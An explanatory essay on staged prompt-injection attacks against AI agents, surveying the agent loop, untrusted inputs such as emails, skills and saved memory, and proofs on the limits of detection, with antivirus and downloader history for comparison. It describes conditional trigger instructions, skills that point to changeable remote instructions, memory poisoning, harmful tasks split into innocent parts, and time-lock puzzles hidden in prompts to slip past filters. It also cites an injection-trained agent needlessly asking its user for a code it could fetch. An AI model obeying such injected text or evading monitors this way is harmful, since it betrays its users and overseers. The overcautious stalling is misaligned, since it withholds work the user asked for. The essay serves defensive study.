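# Staged attacks on AI agents and the limits of inspecting initial instructions

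## How agents take in instructions and how an attack can be staged

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading what they return. The model itself takes in text and produces text, and a surrounding program runs the tools. When the model produces a request to open a file, send an email or run a command, the program carries it out and feeds the result back to the model as text. Companies sell agents for writing software, searching the web and handling correspondence.

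An agent keeps reading while it works, and some of what it reads comes from strangers. This makes staged attacks possible. In a staged attack, the harmful part, which security engineers call the payload, arrives or takes effect only after the agent or its owner has accepted an earlier part that looks harmless. Antivirus makers know a similar trick from programs that look clean on arrival and download harmful code later. How well inspecting text can reveal a staged attack depends on which text someone inspects and when.

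### The agent loop

A user might ask an assistant with access to a mailbox to summarise the morning's messages. The initial instructions the model has before its first step are the system prompt (the developer's account of how the assistant should behave), descriptions of the tools it may use, any skill files (packaged instructions for a particular kind of work) already loaded, and the user's request. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the initial instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also cover file permissions, standing instructions gathered from several sources, and the folder the agent is working in.

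The model now produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding program to do something. Here it would ask for a list of the morning's messages. The program executes the call, adds the list to the earlier text, and sends all of it back to the model. The model then produces its next output, perhaps a call to open the first message, and the program adds the body of that message to the text too. This repeats until the model writes a summary instead of another call. Bolin describes how each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, and how an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. By the end of a long job, the initial instructions can be a small part of the text the model receives.

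### Where other people's text comes in

The user in this example wrote one sentence. Nearly everything else came from someone else, or may have done:

| Text | Who writes it | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's developer | Before the first step |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies each tool | Before the first step, though some suppliers can change them during a run |
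| Names and descriptions of installed skills | Skill authors, often strangers on a marketplace | Before the first step |
| Saved notes and standing instruction files | The user, or the agent itself in an earlier session | Usually before the first step |
| The body of a skill, its extra files, the output of its scripts | The skill's author | When the task seems to call for that skill |
| Sender names and subject lines | Anyone who has the email address | When the agent lists the messages |
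| Message bodies and attachments | Anyone who has the email address | When the agent opens them |
| Linked web pages and shared documents | Site owners, and anyone who can post or edit there | When the agent follows a link |
| Calendar entries and replies from other services | Organisers of meetings, operators of the services | When the agent looks something up |

Skills are partly initial instructions and partly material that the agent reads later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes how the skill format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, loads in three stages. At startup the model receives only each skill's name and description. It receives the full instructions if a request appears to need them, and supplementary files after that. If a skill includes a script, the model receives only the script's output, never its code. An inspector who reads only the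 model's opening text will therefore miss most of a skill. Reading the installed folder on disk would reveal much more of it.

All of this text ends up in one continuous sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares this to an older problem with databases, in which attackers typed commands into form fields. Engineers solved that problem by sending commands and data through separate channels, but a language model has only one. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an order and another as material to work on. Developers can label the passages, but the labels are also just text in the same sequence.

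Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The term dates from 2022. When the text comes in through something the agent retrieves, researchers call it indirect prompt injection, a concept that *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) credits to Greshake and colleagues. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), injected text can change which tool the model selects, what details it fills in, and how it interprets results it already has.

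Tool results often contain legitimate instructions, so training a model to ignore every instruction in them, as a defence against attacks, would also make it ignore ones it should follow. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to change a password and needs a verification code, which it can get through its tools. The ordinary model fetched the code and finished the job. A model trained to resist injection asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task alone. A checker therefore has to work out whether an instruction serves the user's request, which is much harder to tell from the text than whether an instruction is present.

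### Three places to check

A compact notation from *AgentWatcher* (2026) helps here. It writes the agent's state at step t as

Sₜ = (Iᵤ, {Cᵢ, Tᵢ, aᵢ} for i = 1 to t)

where Iᵤ is the user's task, Cᵢ is the outside text that comes in at step i, Tᵢ is the model's reasoning and aᵢ is its action, such as a tool call. If Iᵤ stands for all the initial instructions and not only the user's request, the places where a defender can put a check are easy to tell apart.

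Start-time inspection checks S₀ once, before the agent runs. For the inbox assistant, S₀ contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the skill files and the request, but no emails.

An ingestion filter examines each Cᵢ before it enters the model's context, so it does receive the emails, but usually with little information about their purpose. OpenAI argues in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the more developed attacks now resemble the manipulation of people, and that detecting them in incoming text is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues acknowledge in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that a filter makes attacks harder, because the attacker must deceive two systems, but they say it does not guarantee security.

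A runtime monitor watches the actions aᵢ, with as much of the surrounding state as its designer supplies, and can raise an alarm or block a step. OpenAI describes one such check in ChatGPT, which is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. The check works without establishing whether any particular email was malicious. The weakness of runtime monitoring is that harmful actions can look the same as ordinary ones, such as sending emails, which is much of what assistants are used for. David C therefore advises developers to know what normal operation looks like before they try to log departures from it.

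Actual defences mix these approaches. *AgentWatcher*'s own detector takes the full state Sₜ, as a monitor might, but checks whether the retrieved text contains malicious instructions, as a filter does. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested one defence that reviews every tool result on arrival and another that also examines whatever the agent is about to write to its permanent memory and blocks the write if it looks unsafe.

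The claim that inspection cannot catch staged attacks may thus be true of a check at the start but false of a check on each incoming email. Arguments about the subject often go wrong because the two sides have different checks in mind.

### Four ways to stage an attack

Attackers can spread an attack over time in several ways, which differ in how much an inspector can find in the initial instructions.

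One way to stage an attack is to write out the whole instruction and attach a condition to it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) defines this type by the agent's behaviour. On the request that brings in the planted text, the agent makes the same tool calls it would have made anyway. On a later request that meets the condition, it makes the attacker's tool calls. The condition might be a date, a type of work or an unremarkable phrase from the user. In the paper's experiments, the text arrives in a retrieved document, so an ingestion filter can inspect it. If the text is in a skill file instead, the initial instructions contain both the condition and the payload. This is close to the best case for inspection, because the text is complete and the remaining problem is to recognise it as an attack. Trial runs help less, because the agent behaves normally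 in any run where the condition is never met.

An attacker can also write a skill file that directs the agent to a web page, which is harmless until its owner changes it. Li and colleagues call such a skill "a pointer rather than a specification", and reviewing it does not establish what the page will contain later. They cite a scan of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, relied on outside instructions that someone could change later. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, a study from the security company Snyk, found that 2.9% of the skills on the marketplace ClawHub fetch remote content and execute it, which is a narrower category, and neither figure is a count of attacks. One of Snyk's examples is the skill for Moltbook, a site for AI agents, which has agents check regularly for a new version of its instructions and download it.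 This makes updates convenient to distribute, but it also lets whoever controls the site change what all those agents read.

An inspector can at least see that an address is there. In the Snyk figures, 21% of confirmed malicious skills fetched and executed remote content, compared with 2.9% of all skills in the marketplace. A separate rule, for downloads from suspicious sources, flagged all of the confirmed malicious skills and 10.9% of the marketplace. What a skill fetches, and from where, is a useful warning sign, though a skill may fetch new instructions just to stay up to date. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide for people who write skills, recommends checking every external address before use. It also notes that the content behind an address can change after the user has come to trust the skill, which no check before use can rule out.

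Other attacks leave nothing in the initial instructions. For example, the developer may be honest and the skills sound, but the user asks for a summary of several emails and the fourth contains hostile text. Much of the research literature assumes this kind of attack. In *CounterSteer* (2026), for instance, the attacker controls the content of tool results but has no influence over the system prompt, the user's message or the tool descriptions. Inspecting the initial instructions more carefully would not help, because nothing is wrong with them. This exposure is common. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills bring in third-party content, many of them for good reasons.

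Saved memory can turn incoming data into part of the initial instructions for later sessions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which sorts attacks on language-model applications into seven stages, describes planted text that gets into an application's long-term memory and comes back in every later conversation. A start-time check would include this text if someone repeated the check for each session and covered the saved memory, but a single review when the user installs the assistant would miss it.

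Finally, an attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Looking up a record, summarizing it and emailing the summary are routine actions for an inbox assistant, and they may be harmful only in combination. The initial instructions might contain one innocent-looking part or none. A filter that judges each text separately can be right about every one and still miss the attack, as can a monitor that judges each action separately. Only a check that tracks the sequence can detect it. The evidence here is less direct than for the other arrangements. Brodt and colleagues report methods that wear down a model's refusals over many exchanges and so get past safeguards that examine one exchange at a time. The weakness is similar, but those methods rely more on persuasion than on dividing the task. *Divide and Inject* (2026) examines a related attack in which the injected instruction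 itself comes in fragments that the agent would have to put together.

### The comparison with droppers

Antivirus researchers call a program that installs other programs it carries inside it a dropper, and one that fetches them from the network a downloader, though many studies use the two words interchangeably. A skill file that contains only an address resembles these programs because the file being inspected is not the one that does the harm. Brodt and colleagues extend the comparison with malware by separating attacks whose behaviour is fixed at the moment of injection from attacks that keep a channel open for new orders, known as command and control, so that the payload is settled only when the model runs. But the comparison is loose, because a program has fixed code. An analyst can list the system functions it calls and trace their order, even though undecidability, a limit from mathematical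 logic, prevents any method from settling every case. An agent composes its actions from text as it goes, and Li and colleagues know of no tool that can reliably work out from a skill's written instructions what an agent will do across all the requests it might receive. A downloader must also contain some code for fetching and running the second file, which a scanner can search for. An attacker who writes to the inbox assistant doesn't need to supply that code, because the owner installed the assistant to fetch text and act on it.

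## What proofs say about judging text before a run

Someone who inspects everything the inbox assistant holds before its first step can still miss an attack. The harmful text may not have been sent yet, or it may be there but its effect may take too much computing power to work out. Researchers have proved results about both problems, but the proofs rest on very different assumptions, so some mean more for a working agent than others.

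### The information argument

Write x for the initial instructions and y₁, y₂ and so on for the text that comes in afterwards, such as emails, web pages and tool results. The agent's action at step t is then

aₜ = f(x, y₁, …, yₜ)

where f stands for the model together with the program that runs its tools. Start-time inspection is a function of x alone. Since the later inputs do not appear in it, it gives the same verdict for every sequence of emails that could follow.

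Suppose that 1,000 runs of the assistant begin with the same request, and that in 5 of them the assistant later opens hostile mail. A check based only on the request either allows all 1,000 runs and misses the 5 hostile ones, or blocks them all, including the 995 harmless ones. Blocking each run at random with probability p does not help, because on average it stops the same share p of hostile and harmless runs. The check's detection rate therefore always equals its false-positive rate (the share of harmless runs that it flags).

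| Probability of blocking a run | Hostile runs stopped, on average, of 5 | Harmless runs blocked, on average, of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 199 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 796 |
| 1 | 5 | 995 |

In every row where the check blocks anything, one in 200 blocked runs is hostile, the same proportion as among all runs, so the check does no better than blocking runs at random.

This argument holds even if the inspector has unlimited computing power and a complete copy of the model, and it doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. It does assume that the runs start from the same text. In practice requests differ, and the differences carry some information, since summarising mail from strangers exposes the assistant to more than renaming files does. An inspector can rank tasks by exposure and refuse the worst of them, but the 995 harmless runs of a task would get the same ranking as the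 5 hostile ones.

An inspector of x can also ask whether any later text could lead the agent to do harm. The answer is nearly always yes for an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can send its own, but it may be no for one that cannot send, delete or change anything, in which case the contents of the mail matter much less. This is a reason to restrict what the agent can do. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), such a restriction must take effect by the time the agent first reads untrusted text.

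The argument applies in full when the hostile text arrives only by email. If a skill points to a web page that later changes, x stays the same, so a check can flag the address but cannot distinguish the two versions of the page. The argument does not apply to a conditional instruction in a skill file, or to later sessions that load memory planted in an earlier one, because in those cases x contains the harmful text.

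The same reasoning applies to an ingestion filter that judges each email separately. Its verdict on the third email cannot depend on the first two, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts.

### Programs that contradict their detector

When an inspector can see the whole attack, the difficulty is computational. The classic result comes from *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the paper that opened the academic study of computer viruses. It defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D, that takes the text of any program and returns "virus" if the program is one and "not a virus" otherwise.

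Suppose a program P contains the detector D. When P runs, it applies D to its own text and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If D returns "virus", P infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", P infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, and such a program can be written for any detector, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, credit a critic named Steinparz with finding a small gap in the argument. If D is a virus, P infects something just by running D, so the verdict "virus" is correct. Cohen closed the gap in a later paper with a proof that uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining, for any program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve it in every case. Evans gives an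 easy-to-follow version of the proof in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. The construction starts with any program Q, redirects its file writes to temporary copies so that Q cannot infect anything, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program is a virus exactly when Q finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

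These results don't rule out detecting a known virus. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, there is a detection scheme that catches it, though some other virus can get round that scheme. Selçuk and colleagues recount a theoretical exception from Chess and White, a virus that rewrites itself so that no program can detect it without false alarms, even if the program targets only that virus and analysts have a sample they understand completely.

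The results on triggers are closer to staged attacks. Cohen considered detecting viruses by their behaviour, but observed that they use the same system services as legitimate programs. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A compiler fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, which it does only on particular inputs. To predict whether a given run will be viral, a detector would have to judge those inputs by their appearance. Cohen had just shown that problem to be undecidable, meaning that no procedure settles every case.

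Brumley and colleagues point out that malware can wait for a date, a system event or a command from the network, and that the trigger condition can be any computation, including one that is satisfied only if some other program halts. A tool that always found every trigger would therefore have to solve the halting problem. They still built a tool that explores different paths through a program's code, writes the condition for taking each path as a formula, and uses a solver to look for values that meet the condition. It found the trigger in every piece of real malware they tested, in 2 to 28 minutes.

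A skill file with a conditional instruction contains triggered behaviour in much the same sense, and since skills can include programs, the negative result applies to them too. The tool applies less well because it relies on branches in code. A condition written in English has no branch to trace, since it takes effect only through the model's interpretation. Human review may be easier, though, because an openly worded condition in English is easier to read than one in machine code.

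### Filters for language models

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to extend these limits to language models. It starts from Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting result by showing that any question about what a program computes is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. Because people send programs to language models and get programs back, a filter that tries to block text according to what the program in it would do faces an undecidable problem. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this does not strictly apply to real systems, where texts and memories are finite, so they add a result about model outputs that does apply.

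One proof assumes that a model can follow an instruction to disguise its output reversibly, for example by encrypting it, and that the recipient may know how to undo the disguise. It then requires that a filter which forbids a text also forbid every disguised version of it. Because any permitted text could be a disguised version of a forbidden one, a filter that meets this requirement must permit either everything or nothing.

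The proof depends mostly on this requirement, which is extremely strict. Under it, a filter fails if it lets through a shopping list that two people have agreed will stand for something terrible. Few operators would hold a filter to that standard, and a filter meant to stop most harmful text most of the time does not have to meet it.

Glukhov and colleagues' point about harmful wholes made of permitted parts is more useful for staged attacks. A user can request several innocent pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. The paper's example is a malicious program whose individual functions are all ordinary. No rule that judges each text separately prevents this, not even a simple list of banned words, because every text is permissible. An attack on an agent in harmless-looking parts exploits the same weakness. In the paper's case, the attacker assembles the parts and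 knows the plan, but an outsider who writes to somebody else's agent has to get the agent to assemble them. The plan must then show up in the texts taken together or in the order of the actions, where a check that covers the whole run could look for it.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) take a different approach, based on cryptography. They consider a filter that reads each prompt and either passes it to the model or rejects it. They argue that the filter must take less compute to run than the model, because otherwise one might as well ignore the untrusted model and train a new one with the same resources.

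Their main result, Theorem 1, depends on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a long series of calculations that nobody can shorten by running many computers in parallel. Like much of cryptography, the theorem rests on an unproved assumption, in this case that such puzzles exist. Under that assumption, it states that for any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there is a source that produces harmful prompts about as fast, and a model that obeys them, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

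The proof uses the many small choices that ordinary writing leaves open to carry a hidden message. The message is a puzzle that contains the harmful instruction and takes time to solve. A filter without that time cannot tell the puzzle from random data, so the prompt looks to it exactly like a harmless one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and then acts on the instruction.

The proof's weak point is its model, which Ball and colleagues build specially to recover hidden puzzles from the wording of its prompts, solve them and obey the result. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have turned into real ones before. In 2016, for instance, an attacker took more than 60 million dollars on Ethereum, a platform for automated contracts, through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a fair warning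 against overconfidence, but one case does not show how often contrived weaknesses become real, and the theorem does not show that any existing assistant has the weakness built into this model.

The theorem also does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues prove two further theorems that hold against any filter running in polynomial time (roughly, any filter that is practical to run), but these assume a model that helps the attacker, either by sharing a secret key with them or by publishing a key for them to use. None of the three theorems depends on when the prompt arrives, so they apply to ingestion filters as much as to start-time inspection.

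Theorem 4 also limits what filtering a model's outputs can achieve. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the models do. The standard of harm is as specially built as the second model, since an output's harm depends on what is locked inside it.

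Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to construct where harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with harder cases, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain clients. An agent's tool calls are often much simpler. If the assistant is about to delete the whole mailbox, the effect is obvious. The theorem is therefore a much greater worry for monitors that judge elaborate work than for monitors that look for a few plainly dangerous actions.

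### Claims that could be true

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes an argument that does not depend on a strange model. In its example, an agent receives an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if that statement is true; otherwise, the email is an attack. The text is the same in both cases and need not contain anything that looks like an instruction to a machine.

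Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is proper to pass on information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it is passed. They extend the theory to actions in general. An attacker who wants a forbidden action can lie about any of these factors so that the action would be proper if the lie were true. In the refund email, the attacker lies about the terms by claiming an approval that nobody gave.

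If an attacker can reproduce exactly what an agent would observe when an action is appropriate, the agent must act with the same probability p whether the situation is legitimate or staged. It then carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

The arithmetic of the 1,000 runs also applies here, but the observation now includes much more than x. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian count everything available to the agent when it decides, including the conversation history, its memory, tool results and the outcome of any verification. A runtime monitor that works from the same record therefore has the same limit. It can track every step of the run and still cannot determine whether the head of department approved the refund.

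The theorem does not apply if the agent gets information that distinguishes the two states. The agent could ask the user, demand a cryptographic signature from the sender, or look up the approval in a finance system that the attacker cannot write to. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. They argue informally that attackers can invent an endless variety of claims, while each verification method covers only some of them. Their experiment with paired emails tests how existing filters cope. The informal argument is plausible, but the word "always" in the title depends on this prediction about attackers, not on the theorem.

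The theorem's count of errors also ignores how serious each one is. Refusing a genuine refund until somebody confirms it delays the refund by a day, while paying a false one loses the money. An operator who cannot reduce the total number of errors can still choose which kind to make, and for payments the choice is easy. The choice is harder for an assistant that handles hundreds of small requests a day, because constant confirmations would defeat the purpose of having it.

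### How far the proofs reach

All of these are worst-case results, except the information argument and the related one about false claims. Evans gives the standard reply that impossible does not mean hopeless. Turing's proof constructs one program that a proposed detector gets wrong, but it doesn't show how often the detector is wrong about other programs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studied the typical case by simulating 2.2 million random programs, along with programs designed to contradict their checker. A short test was usually right on the random programs, and he concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the people who write malicious skills are adversaries.

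Real computers are also finite, which in principle makes every question about them decidable. One could run a program until the machine either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it can only repeat itself. This method is of no practical use because even a small computer has too many possible states. Evans gives the example of a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2 to the power of 131,072 possible states, a number with almost 40,000 digits (the essay says 81, which is far too low). Limiting a virus's length or running time helps somewhat. According to Selçuk and colleagues, several versions of the detection problem with such limits are decidable but NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on all cases, although methods that are fast on most may exist.

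Pérez-Acle works out how a time limit changes the problem. Suppose programs may run for at most an hour, and a gatekeeper has to say in advance whether each one will do something forbidden in that time. The gatekeeper can always find out by running the program for an hour in a sandbox. Any method that is much faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. The proof adds a time limit to Cohen's contradiction. A program runs the gatekeeper's method on itself and, if the verdict arrives in time, does the opposite. Declining is reasonable, because the gatekeeper can admit the programs for which it has evidence of safety and send the rest to the sandbox.

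For the inbox assistant, though, a sandbox run before the real one would not include tomorrow's mail. Pérez-Acle studies a purely computational problem, in which a gatekeeper may read all the code and take as long as necessary. People often confuse this with the problem of missing information. For example, a survey of agent authorisation by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, states that predicting whether an agent will take some sensitive action, given an arbitrary input, is mathematically equivalent to the halting problem, and that this makes it impossible to quantify the risk beforehand.

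Shi and colleagues imagine an agent whose system prompt tells it to ignore all outside instructions, simulate some machine, and take a forbidden action if and only if the machine halts. A verifier that could classify every agent of this kind would solve the halting problem. The logic is sound if the agent can carry out any simulation faithfully and for as long as it takes, but their only support for that assumption is a citation to a paper about misusing language models through standard security attacks. A more serious problem is that the trigger is in the system prompt, which the inspector has in full before the run begins, and the agent ignores whatever arrives later. The theorem is therefore about the difficulty of predicting what a known text will do, and it doesn't apply to attacks that depend on text arriving after the inspection.

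The survey gives the example of an assistant with permission to read email, which may use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, depending on what the messages say. This illustrates the information argument well, and would do so even if the halting problem were easy. An operator can still quantify risk despite undecidability by running the assistant on thousands of sample inboxes and counting the failures. The count will be unreliable if attackers change their methods, but because of sampling rather than undecidability.

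*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) treats the question more carefully. It models the agent as a loop that reads its context, requests a program from a computer and adds the result to the context. One such agent requests a harmless program and, if that program returns a result, requests a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program halts, which no algorithm can determine for every input. The difficulty comes from the tools, since a single pass through a language model is a bounded computation. If every tool has a time limit, this particular agent becomes predictable, because it always makes the dangerous request.

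Franco and Gershenson find that safety is decidable by simulation if context, the size of stored values and running time are all limited, and if a program can check the definition of "dangerous". The problem is still PSPACE-complete, and such problems are thought to be even harder than NP-complete ones. Simulation works in their model because the agent's request determines every tool result. A request to open the inbox doesn't determine what a stranger's email says, so someone inspecting the assistant at the start faces a harder problem than this bounded one.

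Cohen concluded that precise detection by behaviour is undecidable, while Evans sees no theoretical reason why a detector that watches programs closely and disrupts malicious behaviour could not be perfect, provided that someone can define malicious behaviour precisely. Pérez-Acle's results help to reconcile these views on monitoring. If a rule forbids a certain operation, watching the program will reveal every violation, though it can never prove that none will come. Cohen was asking whether a legitimate operation is serving an illegitimate purpose, a distinction that lacks the precise definition Evans requires. Secrecy is harder still to monitor, because if the rule is that published output must not depend on a secret, Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every leak. An entry missing from one version of the output may simply be late.

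A monitor can exactly enforce a ban on the inbox assistant sending mail outside the company if it has a reliable list of the company's addresses and controls every route by which mail can leave. It cannot exactly enforce a ban on sending mail the user would object to, because the record may not include the user's wishes.

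## How antivirus file scanning fared against programs that download other programs

Antivirus companies have had to work within the limits set by Cohen's proof since the 1980s. For much of that time, their main tool was the signature scanner, which compares each file with patterns from known harmful files rather than trying to work out what a program will do. The comparison is quick and rarely flags harmless files, but a program that downloads its harmful part later contains very little for a scanner to match.

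### Matching files against known samples

Antivirus companies create signatures from samples of malware. In *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, Griffin, Schneider and colleagues describe how this worked at the antivirus company Symantec in the late 2000s. Customers and rival companies sent in suspicious files, analysts examined them, and several dozen times a day Symantec distributed the resulting signatures to hundreds of millions of users.

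Most of these signatures were hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a whole file. Two different files almost never share a hash, so false alarms are very rare. But changing a single byte changes the hash, so each one typically covered one file. A string signature is a run of bytes copied from the malicious program, and it can match many versions. *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2003) gives the example of Chernobyl, a virus from the late 1990s. Three of its versions differ mainly in the date on which they do their damage, and one string matches all three. A scanner can find that string before a version's date arrives, whereas a trial run would reveal the damage only on that date.

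The hard part of writing a signature is choosing a string that appears in no harmless program. Symantec required a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Griffin and colleagues built a system that chose 48-byte sequences automatically, using a statistical model of harmless software to estimate how likely each sequence was to appear there. It rejected code from shared libraries because harmless programs use it too. Shorter sequences would have covered more malware but caused more false alarms. Symantec had earlier bought a similar method from IBM and found that it raised many false alarms. Symantec's engineers thought the method had worked for IBM because its customers were mostly companies, whose software is easier to collect and test against than the software people install at home. Signatures for emails or skill files are even harder to choose, because harmless text varies more than harmless software.

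Signature scanning also requires that someone has already seen the file or a close variant of it. Symantec observed more than a million distinct malicious files in 2008, more than in all earlier years combined. Signature scanning was still the most common method then, but the signature lists were growing as fast as the malware.

### Disguise

One reason for that growth is that the same program can take many forms in machine code. Christodorescu and Jha tested three commercial scanners on four viruses, and the scanners caught all four. The researchers then altered the viruses' code in simple ways that didn't change its behaviour. None of the scanners caught any of the altered versions, although two of the viruses had been well known for years.

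Their own tool, a static analyser, did much better. It examines a program's code without running it, traces the possible paths through the program and compares them with a generalised description of each virus, so superficial changes make no difference. It caught every altered version and raised no false alarms on four ordinary programs. However, it took about 16 minutes to check a media player of roughly one megabyte, not counting the time other software needed to take the program apart. The test was small, and the tool needed a known virus to build each description.

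In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda applied a stronger disguise to three well-known worms. They tested four commercial scanners and an advanced static analyser that searched for a pattern of behaviour instead of a sequence of bytes. All five tools recognised the original worms. Once the worms were disguised, two of the scanners and the analyser missed all three, and the other two scanners missed one each. Those two did better only because their signatures partly matched data that the disguise had not changed.

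Moser and colleagues also proved that for one form of their disguise, working out exactly what the code computes is NP-hard. Defenders who treated every heavily disguised program as suspicious would also flag software from honest companies that disguise their code to protect it from competitors. Moser and colleagues conclude that static analysis may no longer be enough on its own, and that defenders also need to watch programs run, because most disguises stop working once the code executes.

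Disguise makes the harmful part of a file hard to recognise but doesn't remove it, so more computing time or a better description of the harmful part can help a scanner find it. Christodorescu and Jha point out that their task, finding an altered copy of a known virus, is narrower than the one Cohen showed to be undecidable. Likewise, if an agent's initial instructions contain a malicious instruction in full, a more capable reader may recognise it.

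### Absence

Analyzing a file cannot reveal a payload that the file does not contain. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes an example from ClawHub, a marketplace for skills used by the agent OpenClaw. The skill supposedly worked with Yahoo Finance. VirusTotal runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, and none of them flagged the skill. The package contained almost no code, but its setup instructions told users to download and run a program from elsewhere.

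When VirusTotal submitted the downloaded programs, several engines recognised the Windows one, and 16 recognised the Mac one, which belonged to a known family of password stealers. The engines already had signatures for these programs but missed the skill because the programs were on another server.

A language model that VirusTotal uses to summarise skills did flag the instruction to download and run outside code. This was useful, but it was possible only because the skill described its first step in plain words, and the model could not have identified the password stealer from the skill alone. Legitimate installers also require downloads, though the untrusted source and the insistence on running the file made this request look much more suspicious than most.

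A scanner can usually check again when the payload reaches the disk. This helps against downloaders whose payload is a known program, but much less if the second stage is text for an agent to follow. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reported the project's warning that a skill which uses natural language to direct an agent to do harm "won't trigger a virus signature". Checking that text requires an ingestion filter rather than a list of known files.

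ClawHub now has VirusTotal check skills at publication and daily after that, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). The daily check can catch harmful content added to a skill later, or a file that analysts have only just identified as harmful. It cannot catch a change to a web page that the skill points to. For staged attacks on agents, the absence of harmful content from the scanned files is therefore the more serious of the two problems, as the information argument implies.

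### Old downloaders, new payloads

Downloaders also let attackers keep changing what they delivered. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Malware Downloaders*, Rossow, Dietrich and Bos followed 23 downloader families from February 2010 to February 2012. They drew on 243,000 malware samples, running each for at least an hour on a Windows XP virtual machine with a restricted internet connection. Eleven of the families operated for more than a year, and 18 were still active at the end of the study.

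A typical downloader first contacted a command server, which replied with a list of addresses, and then fetched programs from those addresses. In 18 of the 23 families, the commands and the programs came through separate channels. The operator could therefore replace the programs without changing the downloader.

One downloader family, GoldInstall, delivered 971 distinct payload files in 13,155 successful downloads. Some were different programs, and others were the same program altered to look different. Rossow and colleagues had enough data to check nine families for regular alterations of this kind, and found them in eight. The fastest-changing payload took a new form every 17 minutes, so a hash signature made from one copy would have been out of date before most users received it.

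When measuring lifetimes, Rossow and colleagues left out downloaders with a fixed address written into them, which they considered simple and short-lived, so the 23 families they studied are the longer-lasting kind. They also could not prove that their samples covered all the important families. But some families were active before the study began, so their true lifetimes were longer than the measured ones.

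### Following what a program brings in

Downloading software is not in itself malicious, since browsers, installers and update programs all do it. In *The Dropper Effect* (2015), Kwon, Mondal and colleagues therefore asked whether a program's download history could separate harmful downloaders from harmless ones when their code could not.

The researchers' data came from 5 million Windows computers belonging to Symantec customers who had agreed to share it. One set of records listed the files that appeared on each computer, and another listed web downloads and the program responsible for each. By matching file names, sources and dates, the researchers worked out which program had fetched which file for 50.5 million downloads.

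The researchers drew each computer's downloads as a graph, in which every file is a point and an arrow runs from a downloader to each file it fetched. In one real example, a browser downloads two files, B and D, from the same site, and no one has labelled either of them. B then downloads more files, and antivirus engines recognise two of these as malicious. B now looks suspicious although its own code has not changed, and so does D, because it came from the same site. B's influence graph, as the paper calls it, is everything that can be reached by following the arrows from B. The data contained 19 million influence graphs.

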